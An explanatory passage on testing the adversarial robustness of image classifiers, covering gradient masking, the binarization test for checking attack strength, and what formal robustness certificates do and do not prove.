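Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, count the different kinds of confusion among a network's errors. A hundred cats labelled "dog" count as one confusion, while a cat labelled "dog" and a rabbit labelled "cat" count as two. With ten classes there are 90 possible confusions. To avoid one kind of false alarm, their tool ignores some errors. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are so close that their permitted changes overlap, the tool ignores errors in the overlap because nobody can say which label is right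 there.

The tool searches by picking random points at a fixed distance from each labelled picture. Errors it finds are real evidence of a problem, but finding none is weak evidence of safety. In the earlier example with 150,528 inputs, random changes moved the log-odds only about 1/388 as far as changes aligned with the weights did.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Even a gradient-based attack can make a classifier look safe when it isn't. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth, so 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. The step's output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method moves each value by ε times the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero. The attack therefore leaves the picture unchanged, and the test finds no adversarial examples at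 any ε.

Rounding does not remove the adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker changes each value by 8/255, or about 0.031, in the earlier weighted sum with 150,528 inputs and log-odds of 5. If the pixel values are spread evenly, about 31% of them are close enough to a jump to cross it in the harmful direction, and each of those changes by a full 0.1 after rounding. The average change per value is still 0.031, the same as without rounding, so the log-odds again fall to about −4.4 and the label is wrong. To find this picture, the attacker only has to leave out the rounding step when calculating the gradient.

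Gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are of little use to an attack, can happen when softmax saturates. Developers often introduce it by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how to circumvent defences that depend on it. An attack may therefore fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is weak, and testers can't tell which from the accuracy under attack.

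### Planting an adversarial example

One way to tell these explanations apart is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this with their binarization test, which works on one picture at a time:

1. Generate many slightly altered versions of the picture. Some are well inside the permitted bound and others lie exactly on it.
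2. Keep all the classifier's layers except the last. Replace that one with a new two-class layer, trained to answer "inside" or "edge".
3. Check that the new layer labels all these versions correctly. Each version on the edge is then a known adversarial example, since it is within the bound and gets a different label from the original picture.
4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

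An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of pictures. The new classifier keeps nearly all of the old one's layers, so a rounding step or a saturating layer would usually hinder the attack there too. The researchers also try random changes to the pictures. If those succeed almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In one, the planted example must escape the detector. In the other, the attack must find an example that the detector flags, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector.

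Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had been too weak. Eleven of the evaluations failed it. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of these eleven defences, and the researchers broke the other two themselves. For one of the two, the original attack found a planted example for only 4% of pictures, because a programming mistake let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. After the researchers corrected the mistake and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence's reported accuracy under attack was 99%, but it used a detector that the original attack did not target. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced the accuracy to below 12%.

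Two weak evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the developers had aimed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't catch this error because its two-class layer starts with perfect accuracy, so the predicted and correct labels always match. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

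An attack can also fail the test and still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks scored below 95% even though they had broken the defences they targeted, which suggests that still better attacks exist. Passing is only a minimum requirement for trusting an evaluation. All thirteen defences concerned small changes to each pixel value, so the test gives no information about shortcuts that need larger changes.

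### What a certificate proves

A formal certificate doesn't depend on the strength of an attack, because it is a proof about every permitted change at once. Downing and Bultan write the claim for a picture x and a distance r in a form equivalent to

$$\text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_2 \le r$$

If a two-class classifier computes its log-odds z as a weighted sum of its inputs, an input change of Euclidean length r can move z by at most r times the length of the weight vector w. This proves that the label can't change while r is less than |z|/‖w‖.

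Deep networks take more work to check. A simple method tracks the range of values that each neuron could take under the permitted changes to the image. If two inputs to a neuron both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and after ReLU it lies between 0 and 0.2. The method computes these ranges layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit for "cat" is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

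The ranges can be wider than necessary. If a later neuron subtracts that ReLU output from an identical copy, the result is always zero, but a program that treats the two copies separately allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width accumulates over many layers, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

Certificates therefore give a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy under the worst permitted changes, and attacks give an upper limit. Suppose a classifier labels all of 1,000 pictures correctly, a program certifies 400 of them, and an attack succeeds on 350. The accuracy under the worst permitted changes is then between 40% and 65%, because the other 250 pictures have been neither certified nor successfully attacked. The 75.3% in Bunzel's survey of CIFAR-10 models is an upper limit of this kind. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues noted that certified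 defences had not yet reached the robustness of adversarial training.

A program can also certify a wrong answer, as in the Shadow Attack, because the formula doesn't include the correct label. The table gives the certified distance for the intended and faulty rules from the cow and camel example.

| Picture | Intended rule, 5s | Certified below | Faulty rule, s + 4b | Certified below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
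| Cow on grass | cow | 1.00 | cow | 1.21 |
| Cow on sand | cow | 1.00 | camel | 0.73 |

For the cow on sand, the faulty rule's certificate correctly guarantees that no change shorter than 0.73 will alter the label "camel".

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies. This measure excludes certified mistakes, but only on pictures in the test set. If the tests contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, the faulty rule has a certified accuracy of 100% at a distance of 1.2, while the intended rule has 0%. The faulty rule gets the larger guarantee because it spreads its weight over two measurements. Turning grass into sand is a change of length 2, which is outside the guarantee, so the certificate is valid even though the rule still uses the shortcut.

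Real networks trained this way also have faults that a guarantee about small changes doesn't cover. The DeepInspect study tested three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with a provably robust method. All three were unusually likely to confuse cats with dogs, birds with deer and cars with trucks on ordinary test pictures.
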